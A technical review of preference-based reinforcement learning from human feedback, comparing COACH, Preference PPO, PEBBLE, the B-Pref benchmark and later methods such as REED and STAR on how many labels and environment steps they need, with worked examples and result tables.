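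If people do rate actions relative to the current policy, this assumption can make an agent unlearn correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example on the TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. One reward was less than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so again.

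Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tried to give COACH a memory as well. Their version, Deep COACH, stores each signal with up to ten of the steps that led to it. It also stores the probability that the policy gave each action at the time. After every new step, the program draws 16 of these windows at random and averages their updates. When it replays an old action, it multiplies the action's contribution by

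current probability of the action / probability when the agent took it

The agent learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained it, and each task took fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes. The patrol runs lasted 500 steps with 16 windows per step, so the program used each signal about 80 times or more. The step count excludes 10,000 images from a random policy, which the researchers had used beforehand to train the agent's visual system.

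The correction accounts for the change in how often the policy takes an action, but not for the change in what the signal means. The ratio is always positive, so old praise for a mediocre action keeps pushing the policy towards that action, even after the trainer would have started to criticise it.

Replay caused occasional lapses. Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut through the middle of the room after a few replay updates, though it usually recovered after a few more. Arumugam and colleagues call this minor forgetting and don't test whether outdated signals caused it. Their Deep TAMER agent also forgot what it had learned, in some runs irreversibly.

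### Running on without new labels

Preference PPO's slow learning does not always waste labels, because once the reward model is good enough, the policy can train against it for as long as necessary without new labels. At the 2017 price of half a millionth of a dollar per step, 5 million additional steps cost $2.50, about as much as 150 labels at 1.7 cents each. If those steps bring the policy to the target, no labels have been wasted.

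Poor sample efficiency therefore leads to poor feedback efficiency only if the query schedule keeps requesting labels for as long as the agent trains, if it uses them up before the policy reaches the behaviour that matters, or if the number of steps is capped. With a limit of 1 million steps, Preference PPO gets 125 batches on Quadruped. If it needs 300, it will seem to need better labels when it mostly needs more training. The cap may be unavoidable on a physical robot, but in a simulator it is often just where the experimenters chose to end the plot.

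The 2017 runs support this view, since TRPO nearly matched its true-reward baseline with 700 labels. The PEBBLE results complicate it. Lee and colleagues plotted the level at which each method eventually settled, and Preference PPO settled below PPO trained on the true reward. More steps would not have closed that gap, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation.

The timing of the labels might be part of the cause. Christiano and colleagues spread their labels over the run at a decreasing rate. Lee and colleagues divided Preference PPO's budget of 1,400 or 2,100 labels into about 30 equal-sized sessions and did not test a slower schedule. The missing entropy bonus and the different tasks are other possible causes, and the experiments don't separate them.

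A schedule based on policy updates or measured progress would suit PPO better. Spreading 2,000 labels evenly over a 4-million-step run would give 4 per batch instead of 50. The reward model would then be poor for longer at the start, so some front-loading would still make sense. In the B-Pref study, Lee and colleagues tried increasing and decreasing schedules and found little difference in most environments, but they tested them on PEBBLE, which can relabel its old steps, so bad timing hurts it less.

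### Thousands of robots at once

Fast simulators have since made environment steps much quicker to collect. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes PPO as a common baseline for legged robots because it is simple and works well with large batches of parallel simulation. It cites earlier work in which policies learned to walk in minutes on graphics processors.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) trained a humanoid in 4,096 parallel environments, compared with Preference PPO's 16. The "preferences" in its title are weights on competing objectives, not human labels. Each robot took 50 actions a second, so two actions each produced 8,192 steps in 0.04 seconds of simulated time, more steps than a whole batch in the Quadruped experiments.

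A query schedule based on steps would make no sense there. At 200 labels every 32,000 steps, the first session would come after each robot had taken about eight actions, before any of them had produced a 50-step segment. The full budget of 2,000 labels would run out after 1.6 simulated seconds. If queries were scheduled by the policy's progress instead, the same budget could last for the whole run, and the number of steps the on-policy learner needs would hardly matter.

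The obvious test would be to give PPO and an off-policy learner the same number of human labels in such a simulator, time the queries to suit each learner, and train both until they stop improving. *MAPL* (2026) offers related but indirect evidence. It trained four-legged robots using only a learned reward, and the resulting policies matched or beat those trained on expert-designed rewards. A language model supplied the preferences by ranking the robots' behaviour separately for velocity tracking, smoothness and stability. The result supports the idea that preferences can teach locomotion, but because it compares rewards rather than learners, it doesn't show how many human labels an on-policy learner would need.

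## PEBBLE: reusing old experience under a new reward model

Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to save both environment steps and human labels. They built it on SAC, which stores old steps and keeps learning from them, whereas an agent trained on thousands of simulated robots in parallel can discard its experience. To make SAC work with a learned reward, they added a period of exploration before the first query and relabelled the whole replay buffer whenever the reward model changed.

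A run goes as follows:

1. The agent explores for a few thousand steps with no task reward, and the replay buffer stores every step.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from stored experience, and the teacher compares them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer.
5. SAC trains the policy and the critic on the buffer while the agent keeps acting and adding steps. After a fixed number of steps, the program returns to stage 2.

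Once the labels run out, only stage 5 continues.

### Exploring before the first query

People find it hard to compare the incoherent movements of a new policy, so Lee and colleagues first train it on an exploration reward that needs no human input. The aim is to maximise the entropy of the states the agent visits,

H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

which is large when the visits spread over many different states.

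The program doesn't know the density p(s), but it can estimate it from the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds N states and the k-th nearest one to s lies at distance d. A ball of radius d around s then contains k of the N states, so the density near s is roughly proportional to k / (N dᴰ), where D is the number of dimensions of the state. Taking the negative logarithm gives D log d plus terms that are the same for every state at that moment. Dropping those terms and the constant factor D leaves

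exploration reward = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest stored state.

The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 away and 0.69 if it is 2.0 away. A robot that lies still keeps visiting states similar to those already in the buffer, so its reward keeps falling. A new posture earns a high reward until the buffer contains many states similar to it.

Nothing in this formula refers to the task, so an agent can earn as much reward lying upside down as standing. The result also depends on units. A joint velocity that ranges over tens of units affects the distance far more than an angle that ranges over one or two, unless someone rescales them.

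Exploration takes steps but no labels, so it means spending more on steps to save on labels. When Apple researchers re-ran PEBBLE for *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, exploration took up the first 9,000 steps of each run, which the learning curves include. On the hypothetical robot at $5 an hour and ten steps a second, 9,000 steps take 15 minutes and cost $1.25, about the same as 75 labels at 1.7 cents each. In the cheap simulator, they cost less than half a cent. Exploration therefore pays for itself if it saves one label in the simulator or 75 on the robot.

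Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had dealt with the same early problem by first training the agent to imitate human players, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. The agent made no progress from preferences alone on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore. PEBBLE doesn't need a skilled player, but its experiments use simulated bodies, which can reach a wide range of postures by moving about. They include nothing comparable to Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long and exact sequence of moves.

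PEBBLE uses the exploration reward only in the first phase. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a successor, RUNE, which also rewards novelty later in training and measures novelty by how much the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ.

### Choosing the queries

The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss, as in 2017, and PEBBLE likewise uses an ensemble of three networks. Lee and colleagues tried two ways to find informative pairs. One is the 2017 rule, which picks the pairs on which the networks disagree most. The other picks the pairs with the highest entropy in the predicted answer,

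H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first segment. This is greatest at P = 0.5.

The two rules can select different pairs. Suppose two clips show equally good strides, and the networks have learned this. All three predict 0.5, so the entropy is at its maximum, but the disagreement is zero. Under the entropy rule, the pair would go to the teacher, whose answer would add almost no information to the reward model. If the three networks instead predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but an answer would show that at least one network is wrong.

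### What relabelling changes

SAC trains its critic towards the target r + γ V(s′). In full, the value of the next state is

V(s′) = E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy and α sets the size of a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The critic can compute V(s′) afresh at every update, because the buffer holds the next state. The reward r is the only part of the target that can go out of date in storage.

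This example uses three stored steps in which a robot started from the same position and did different things. The rewards are invented, as in the earlier lunge example. To keep the arithmetic simple, V(s′) is 5.0 in all three cases and γ is 0.99, so the second term of each target is 4.95.

| Stored step | Old reward | New reward | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward lunge | 0.9 | −0.2 | 5.85 | 4.75 |
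| Steady stride | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.05 | 5.55 |
| Standing still | 0.3 | 0.0 | 5.25 | 4.95 |

Under the old rewards, the lunge has the highest target and the stride the lowest. Relabelling reverses this. As the critic learns the new targets, SAC makes the stride more likely from that position, even if the robot last tried a stride 100,000 steps ago.

The effect grows as training continues, because the targets of earlier states include the estimated values of later ones. If every reward along a long path is too high by 0.1, the estimated value at its start can become too high by as much as 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, which is twice the value of the next state in the example. A small error in the stored rewards can therefore make a poor path look much better than a good one.

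Relabelling also makes the exploratory steps useful for the task. The buffer first stores each of these steps with an exploration reward, which measures how unfamiliar the state was. After the first labelling session, PEBBLE replaces that reward with the reward model's estimate of how well the step serves the task. Otherwise, SAC would keep learning from those steps to seek unfamiliar states.

Recomputing the stored rewards takes extra computing time. With a feedback session every 20,000 steps, the program recomputes 20,000 rewards the first time, 40,000 the second and 200,000 the tenth, or 1.1 million over the ten sessions. Each reward takes one pass through a small network, so recomputing them all takes little time compared with running a robot for 200,000 steps.

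Ibarz and colleagues had already combined an off-policy algorithm with preferences in 2018. Their replay buffer stored no rewards, and the reward model computed each reward when the program drew the step for an update. SAC would get the same targets this way as it does from PEBBLE's relabeling, but with 200,000 updates of 256 stored steps each, computing rewards on demand would take 51 million evaluations instead of 1.1 million.

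Ibarz and colleagues showed that a replay buffer can work with a changing reward, which Christiano and colleagues had not tested. They did not show that it saves steps, because they trained for 50 million steps, the same as the 2017 Atari runs. PEBBLE applied the idea to simulated robots, where SAC already needed far fewer steps than on-policy algorithms when it trained on the true reward.

Later systems have kept PEBBLE's relabeling step. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets its preferences from foundation models, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE and relabels the whole buffer each time it learns a new reward model.

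### When the labels run out

Walker and Cheetah had a session of 140 queries every 20,000 steps, so the budget of 1,400 labels lasted ten sessions. Sessions on Quadruped had half as many queries, so the same budget lasted twice as long.

| Task | Labels per session | Sessions | Steps when the labels run out | Labels per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 140 | 10 | about 200,000 | 7 |
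| Quadruped | 70 | 20 | about 400,000 | 3.5 |

PEBBLE collects 10% of its labels in the first session on Walker and Cheetah, and 5% on Quadruped. The clips in that session come from an agent that has already explored. Christiano and colleagues collected 25% of their labels at the start, on clips from an untrained policy.

After the last feedback session, PEBBLE becomes ordinary SAC with a fixed reward, and all the steps in the buffer carry rewards from the final model. Without relabelling, old rewards would remain in the buffer long afterwards. If the buffer kept every step of a Walker run, half of its contents at 400,000 steps and a fifth at 1 million would predate the final reward model. Many of those rewards would be nearly right, because the later versions of the model probably differ little from the final one, but the earliest could be badly wrong.

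This schedule suits a fast learner, because the agent has to show behaviour close to what the task requires before the labels run out.

The schedule would also suit a person working with a real robot. At four seconds an answer, a session of 140 queries takes about nine minutes. At ten steps a second, the robot then takes 33 minutes to gather the next 20,000 steps, during which nobody has to watch it.

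### Matching the true reward on three locomotion tasks

The three tasks (Cheetah-run, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk) come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies and tasks. A simulated teacher answered the queries without errors. Lee and colleagues averaged ten runs for each curve.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

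Comparing each method with its own true-reward baseline helps to separate the two efficiencies. If SAC is a better optimiser than PPO, PEBBLE could score higher than Preference PPO even if both made equally good use of their labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the final scores were these:

| | Trained on the true reward | Trained on labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC and PEBBLE | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
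| PPO and Preference PPO | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |

PEBBLE would then score twice as much as Preference PPO. A factor of 900 / 600 = 1.5 would come from SAC doing better than PPO with the true reward. The remaining factor of 1.00 / 0.75 = 1.33 would come from the difference in how much each method lost by learning from labels instead of the true reward. The published curves show both differences, so SAC's advantage on the true reward can't fully explain PEBBLE's lead.

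The separation is only partial, though, because the baselines train on a fixed reward and so don't measure how well each optimiser handles a changing one. Preference PPO might lose more than PEBBLE because its labels produced a worse reward model or because PPO responded worse to an equally good one, and the ratio doesn't show which.

The ratio also depends on when it is measured. In the Apple re-run, it is an average over all of training, and the order reverses. On Walker, with 500 labels from an error-free teacher, the ratio is 0.74 for PEBBLE and 0.95 for Preference PPO. If each method's baseline is its own optimiser, as the definition of the ratio suggests, speed may explain the reversal. SAC improves quickly on the true reward, so PEBBLE falls behind it while exploring and while its reward model is still poor. PPO improves slowly, so Preference PPO has time to collect labels before its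 baseline pulls ahead. A method with a slow optimiser can therefore score well on this measure while needing many more steps.

A tie with the baseline also doesn't show how few labels a method needs. If PEBBLE matches SAC with 1,400 labels, then 1,400 is an upper limit on the number it needs for that performance, and 1,000 might have been enough.

### Robotic manipulation

Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE on Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and measured how often the arm succeeded. PEBBLE again matched SAC trained on the true reward and did better than Preference PPO, but it needed far more labels than on the locomotion tasks, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 depending on the task.

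At four seconds and 1.7 cents a label, these budgets would take a person about 3 to 56 hours and cost $42 to $833. The 1,400 locomotion labels would take about an hour and a half and cost $23. Even the smallest manipulation budget is larger than the 700 labels with which TRPO nearly matched its baseline on the 2017 robotics tasks. Because the tasks are different, we can't conclude much about the two methods from this comparison, but it shows how much a label count depends on the task.

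One likely reason for the larger budgets is that success in manipulation depends on brief events. Almost any clip of a walking robot shows part of its repeated stride. An arm has to reach an object, touch it in the right way and then move it, and many early clips show none of these steps. Exploration may also help less in manipulation, since an arm can visit a wide range of positions without touching anything.

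Lee and colleagues could collect tens of thousands of labels because the teacher was a program. Unlike a person giving 50,000 answers, it made no mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes RIME, a later method that tries to filter out wrong labels during training.

### Removing parts of PEBBLE on Quadruped

Lee and colleagues varied PEBBLE's parts on Quadruped-walk to find out which mattered. Relabelling made a large difference. Pre-training (the exploration phase) then improved both learning speed and final performance.

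Lee and colleagues suggest that exploration improves final performance because more varied behaviour leads to a better reward model. If exploration only gave the agent a head start, an agent without it should eventually catch up. If they are right, an agent that spends its early labels on poor clips may be left with a worse reward model after the budget runs out, and additional steps will not repair it.

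Relabelling and pre-training also depend on each other, so their effects don't simply add up. Pre-training fills the buffer with varied steps, but SAC can learn the task from them only after relabelling replaces their exploration rewards with the reward model's. Relabelling helps more when the buffer contains varied behaviour for the new reward model to distinguish.

The disagreement and entropy rules both did better than random pairs on Quadruped, but gave no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah. In the 2017 experiments, random pairs sometimes did better than disagreement, and Ibarz and colleagues went back to random selection because the ensemble gave no improvement and slowed down reward model updates. The benefit on Quadruped may come from its more complicated body, which offers more kinds of behaviour to ask about, but a single task is weak evidence for that.

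Longer segments gave better results than single steps for the same number of labels, as in 2017. Part of the advantage arises because each query counts as one label, however many steps it shows. A query about two 50-step segments shows the teacher 100 steps, while a query about two single steps shows only two. A simulated teacher takes no time to answer either, and the 2017 trials found that even people save little time on very short clips.

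These effects may be larger or smaller on other bodies, because Lee and colleagues tested most of the changes only on Quadruped. On a simpler body, a random policy might already produce clips that a teacher can tell apart, and pre-training would then matter less.

### Which difference explains the lead?

PEBBLE and Preference PPO differ in several ways at once. PEBBLE uses SAC while Preference PPO uses PPO, and in the main comparison only PEBBLE explores before the first query. They also choose queries differently and use different session sizes. Preference PPO received 70 labels per session under its larger budget and 45 under its smaller one. SAC's objective includes a bonus for random actions, which Preference PPO lacked, and this might also favour PEBBLE.

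The results therefore show that PEBBLE as a whole did better than Preference PPO, but not how much of its lead came from reusing old experience, which is the part of the argument that concerns sample efficiency.

Lee and colleagues did isolate one factor by adding pre-training to Preference PPO, which helped on Quadruped and Walker. Some of PEBBLE's lead over the original Preference PPO therefore does not come from the replay buffer. But the comparison measures only how much exploration helps PPO and does not change the optimisers or the query rules.

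In the Quadruped ablation, relabelling changed the results substantially while SAC and the task stayed the same. This shows that out-of-date rewards were a problem for an off-policy learner and that relabelling fixed much of it. The ablation does not show that SAC with relabelling uses labels better than PPO does, because it compares two versions of SAC.

A cleaner experiment would give both optimisers the same exploration phase, query rule and label schedule. Lee and colleagues partly did this in the B-Pref study, where both methods had pre-training and disagreement-based queries, and PEBBLE still led in most environments. This makes it more likely that the optimiser and its stored experience explain part of the lead. Even a fully matched comparison would not separate their effects, because SAC differs from PPO in more than its replay buffer. An experimenter could isolate the effect of stored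 experience by gradually shrinking PEBBLE's buffer, so that it discarded older experience sooner, and measuring how many more labels PEBBLE needed at each size.

### Fifty to two hundred human answers

Lee and colleagues also taught several behaviours themselves, with 50 to 200 queries each and at most an hour of human time. They used 50 queries to teach a cart to swing its pole round like a windmill, 50 to teach the Hopper to do a backflip, and 200 to teach the Quadruped to wave a front leg. They could choose which leg it waved and which way the pole turned, so the labels controlled the details of the behaviour, not just whether the agent moved.

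Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to train a backflip in 2017, 18 times as many as PEBBLE. The reduction is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but it doesn't measure one, because nobody knows whether the two policies performed equally well. Both groups acted as their own trainers and judged the flips by eye.

Human time may also have fallen by less than the number of labels. At four seconds each, 50 answers would take just over three minutes and 900 would take an hour. But the reported limit of one hour would allow 72 seconds for each of 50 answers, or 18 seconds for each of 200. If the trainer has to wait while the agent gathers new experience, even a few labels can take most of an hour.

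Matching the true-reward baseline isn't always the right goal, as one trial showed. An agent trained on the standard reward for the two-legged Walker got the maximum score while walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human labels to teach it to use both legs. Under the standard reward, the new gait could at best have tied with the one-legged gait, so a simulated teacher answering from that reward would not have favored using both legs.

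## B-Pref and later studies: comparing methods on continuous control tasks

The PEBBLE results came from a simulated teacher that never made a mistake. People do make mistakes, and two methods that perform equally well with a perfect teacher may perform differently when the teacher is careless. Later in 2021, Lee and colleagues released B-Pref, a benchmark with a common set of tasks, simulated teachers and scores. Several later studies reuse its tasks or code, but they allow different numbers of labels and steps and compute scores differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

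### Four tasks and one score

B-Pref has two locomotion tasks, Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, and two manipulation tasks from Meta-World, in which a robot arm presses a button (Button Press) or sweeps an object into a hole (Sweep Into). The agent observes joint positions and similar measurements, not camera images, and the true reward gives credit for partial progress. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions because the separate difficulties of learning from images and rare rewards would obscure how well a method learns from preferences.

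The score is

normalised return = average return of the agent trained on labels / average return of the agent trained on the true reward

An agent that earns 720 where the baseline earns 900 therefore scores 0.8. On the manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues measured success rates instead of returns. To assess feedback efficiency, they compared scores under several label budgets, from 500 to 2,000 on the locomotion tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the manipulation tasks. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the scores, so one failed run couldn't lower the result much.

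### Six simulated teachers

Each teacher answers from the true reward, but five of the six depart from it in some way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the query if neither segment earns enough reward |
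| Equal | Declares a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |

The simulated teacher Mistake is as likely to err on an obvious pair of segments as on a close one, while the simulated teacher Stoc errs mostly on close pairs. If the segments' total rewards differ by 5, Stoc picks the better segment 99% of the time, but if they differ by 0.2, it does so only 55% of the time. An untrained robot earns very little reward, so its segments differ by small amounts and Stoc's early answers are close to random.

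Myopic multiplies the weight of a step by 0.9 for each step further from the end, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight. Equal and Skip adjust their thresholds to the agent's current skill. For example, if the agent earns 600 over a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step segment earns 30, and Equal declares a tie when two totals differ by less than 3, a tenth of that average.

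### What wrong labels cost

Even with exploration and disagreement-based queries, Preference PPO converged to lower scores than PEBBLE in most environments, especially on the manipulation tasks. Lee and colleagues tuned how often Preference PPO received labels on those tasks and how many it received at a time, so a poor query schedule is unlikely to explain the gap there.

Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. B-Pref shows this only in charts. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple give figures in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, for which they re-ran PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher. These are PEBBLE's scores on Quadruped, averaged over training:

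| Labels | Oracle | Mistake | Stoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

With 2,000 labels from Mistake, about 10% of them wrong, PEBBLE did about as well as with 500 correct labels from Oracle. Going from 500 to 2,000 labels raised the score by 0.38 with Oracle but by only 0.07 with Mistake. The errors lowered the score less on Walker, where PEBBLE scored 0.76 with 1,000 labels from Mistake and 0.74 with 500 from Oracle.

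The loss function helps explain why a few wrong answers do so much harm. Suppose the reward model predicts a 99% chance that the teacher will prefer a steady walk to a fall. The correct answer differs from this prediction by only 0.01, while a wrong one differs by 0.99 and produces a gradient 99 times as large. The wrong answer also stays in the dataset, and relabelling then spreads the resulting error through the replay buffer.

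Lee and colleagues tried to limit this with label smoothing, training the model towards 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. It brought only marginal gains on Walker with 500 labels from the simulated teacher Mistake.

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got better results with Equal, which allows ties, than with Oracle. In the Apple runs with 500 labels, Equal scored 0.66 and Oracle 0.56. One likely reason is that Oracle has to pick a winner even when two segments are almost equally good, and the loss then pushes their predicted total rewards apart as if the difference mattered. Choosing queries by uncertainty produced more ties than choosing them at random, and still led to higher returns.

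### Steps that a converged score leaves out

B-Pref's main scores describe agents that have finished learning, so an agent that reaches 0.9 after 500,000 steps gets the same score as one that reaches it after 5 million. Lee and colleagues also plot learning curves, with dotted lines marking the level that PPO and Preference PPO eventually reach, which suggests that both were still improving where the curves end.

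Scoring at convergence is a reasonable way to measure feedback efficiency because it doesn't penalise a method for a slow optimiser, but it doesn't measure sample efficiency. Stopping every method after the same number of steps can understate the feedback efficiency of a slow learner, which may only need more training. In the Apple experiments on Walker, training stopped after only about 31 PPO batches.

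Metcalf and colleagues combine speed and final performance in one number by averaging the ratio of the agent's return to the baseline's over the whole run. Suppose that two agents, one fast and one slow, earn the following returns:

| Steps | Baseline | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 800 | 720 | 320 |
| 750,000 | 900 | 870 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

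Both agents match the baseline at the end, so each would have a final score of 1.00, but their averaged scores are 0.84 and 0.59. An agent that learns fast and then gets stuck at 59% of the baseline could also have an averaged score of 0.59. More steps would help the slow agent but not the stuck one.

The averaged score can also exceed 1, and early results can inflate it. If the baseline has earned 20 at some early point and the other agent 40, the ratio there is 2, and it counts as much in the average as any later ratio.

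### Getting more from each label

Several later methods keep PEBBLE's basic loop and try to get by with fewer labels.

SURF (2022) creates extra training data for the reward model. It labels pairs that nobody has judged with the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, and crops judged segments into shorter clips that keep the original label. Pseudo-labels need no human feedback, but they can reinforce the model's existing errors.

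RUNE (2022) adds its bonus for disagreement between the reward models to the predicted reward, so the agent seeks out behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the existing labels. In effect, it uses environment steps to find more informative clips. Meta-Reward-Net, a third method from 2022, takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model.

Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), trains most of the reward network on unlabeled steps. The network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and learns to predict the next state's encoding from it. A final layer, trained on the labels, converts the same encoding into a reward. Two actions with similar outcomes should get similar encodings, so a label on one also affects the predicted reward of the other. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments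 cover at most 5,000 steps, but the prediction task can use every step in the buffer.

One version of REED, called distillation, makes the predicted encoding of the next state as similar as possible to the actual one. It can fail by giving every state the same encoding, which makes the predictions useless even though they are perfectly accurate. This often happened on the manipulation tasks, where the observations in the buffer were very similar. A contrastive version, which also has to distinguish the actual next state from other states, was more robust.

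The table shows the Apple results with an error-free teacher, averaged over training and over ten runs. The step counts are those listed for the SAC baseline.

| Task | Labels | Steps | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 500,000 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 500,000 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
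| Quadruped | 50 | 1 million | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 1 million | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 500,000 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 500,000 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 1 million | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
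| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

REED has the highest average, 0.64 against 0.46 for PEBBLE, but no method scores highest in every setting. On Cheetah, SURF scores higher than PEBBLE with 50 labels and lower with 500, so a study with only one label budget could have ranked them either way. RUNE nearly doubles PEBBLE's score on Quadruped with 500 labels, but scores lower than PEBBLE on Cheetah and Button Press. Perhaps extra exploration helps with a complicated body, but on other tasks it takes up steps that the agent could have used to work on the task itself.

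Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED needs only 50 labels to match what existing methods achieve with 500. Against PEBBLE, their table supports this only on Quadruped, where the distillation version scores 0.65 with 50 labels and PEBBLE scores 0.56 with 500. On Walker, the best REED score with 50 labels is 0.66, compared with PEBBLE's 0.74 with 500, and on Cheetah it is 0.70 compared with 0.86. (The abstract also credits REED with 83% on Quadruped with 50 labels, but the table lists that figure under Meta-Reward-Net.)

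Comparing the number of labels each method needs to reach the same score gives a better estimate of the saving. On Walker, contrastive REED scored 0.85 with 250 labels, a quarter of the 1,000 that PEBBLE needed.

On manipulation tasks, some of REED's gain may come from its reward network, which encodes states and actions separately, rather than from predicting the next state. Metcalf and colleagues also tested this network without the prediction task. With 2,500 labels, the network alone scored 0.58 on Button Press and 0.33 on Sweep Into, better than either PEBBLE or the full contrastive method. On Walker with 500 labels, it scored 0.68, slightly below PEBBLE, so the prediction task seems to account for the improvement there.

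REED also helped Preference PPO less than it helped PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to Preference PPO's slow learning, which gives the prediction task less varied experience to train on. If they are right, poor sample efficiency can make a label-saving technique less effective, even when the label budget stays the same.

### SEER and STAR: limiting overconfidence

When labels are scarce, the reward model can overfit the few labelled pairs, and the critic can overestimate the value of actions that the agent has rarely or never tried. These errors can compound each other. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses both with a method called SEER, which smooths the labels and trains a second, more conservative critic that uses only actions found in the replay buffer. A penalty keeps the policy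 close to the actions to which this second critic assigns high values.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, presented a method with the same two parts, which they call margin regularisation and policy regularisation. They also explain why smoothing helps. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the predicted totals of the two segments move further apart, so training keeps widening the gap. If the target for the preferred segment is 1 − ε instead of 1, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals 1 − ε. In the Bradley-Terry model, this happens at a gap of

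R(σ₁) − R(σ₂) = log[(1 − ε) / ε]

For ε = 0.05, the value listed for SEER, the gap is 2.9, or about 0.06 per step over 50 steps. The reward model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so without smoothing the gap could in principle grow to 100.

Lee and colleagues had tried this same amount of smoothing against wrong labels, with little success. Bai and colleagues used it in their online tests with labels that were correct but few, where the danger is overfitting. They found that larger values of ε worked better on tasks with few labels and smaller values on tasks with many, which is consistent with smoothing reducing overfitting.

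Margin regularisation and policy regularisation both contribute to STAR's results. On Cheetah with 100 labels, the agent reached a return of 492 with neither, 580 with margin regularisation alone, 609 with policy regularisation alone and 714 with both. On the same task, the critic overestimated the true value by 7% in STAR, compared with 25% in Meta-Reward-Net and 32% in SURF.

STAR averaged 0.94 of SAC's score across three locomotion and three manipulation tasks. With the same number of labels on each task, Meta-Reward-Net averaged 0.70, PEBBLE 0.53 and SURF 0.43. SURF did worse than PEBBLE in this comparison but better on average in the Apple tests. The two studies used different budgets, tasks and scoring methods, and any of these could explain the reversal.

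Each of STAR's results averages only five runs. The teacher in these tests made no errors, so the results don't show whether STAR would still perform well with the wrong answers that hurt PEBBLE so badly. STAR also updates its policy with TD3, an off-policy algorithm related to SAC, which may explain some of its lead over PEBBLE. SEER is not independent support for STAR, because the two papers share a first author, use the same label budgets and report identical scores on stored data.

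Bai and colleagues also taught four behaviours, including a high jump and a backflip, with 50 human queries each. PEBBLE had needed the same number for the backflip.

### One task, several budgets

The next table collects results from different studies. A dash marks a gap.

| Method and study | Task | Labels | Steps | Score | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, original study | Cheetah | 1,400 | — | Level with SAC | Error-free |
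| PEBBLE, B-Pref | Walker, Quadruped | 500 to 2,000 | To convergence | Usually above Preference PPO | All six |
| PEBBLE, Apple | Cheetah | 500 | 500,000 | 0.86, averaged over training | Error-free |
| SURF, Apple | Cheetah | 500 | 500,000 | 0.56, averaged over training | Error-free |
| RUNE, Apple | Cheetah | 500 | 500,000 | 0.61, averaged over training | Error-free |
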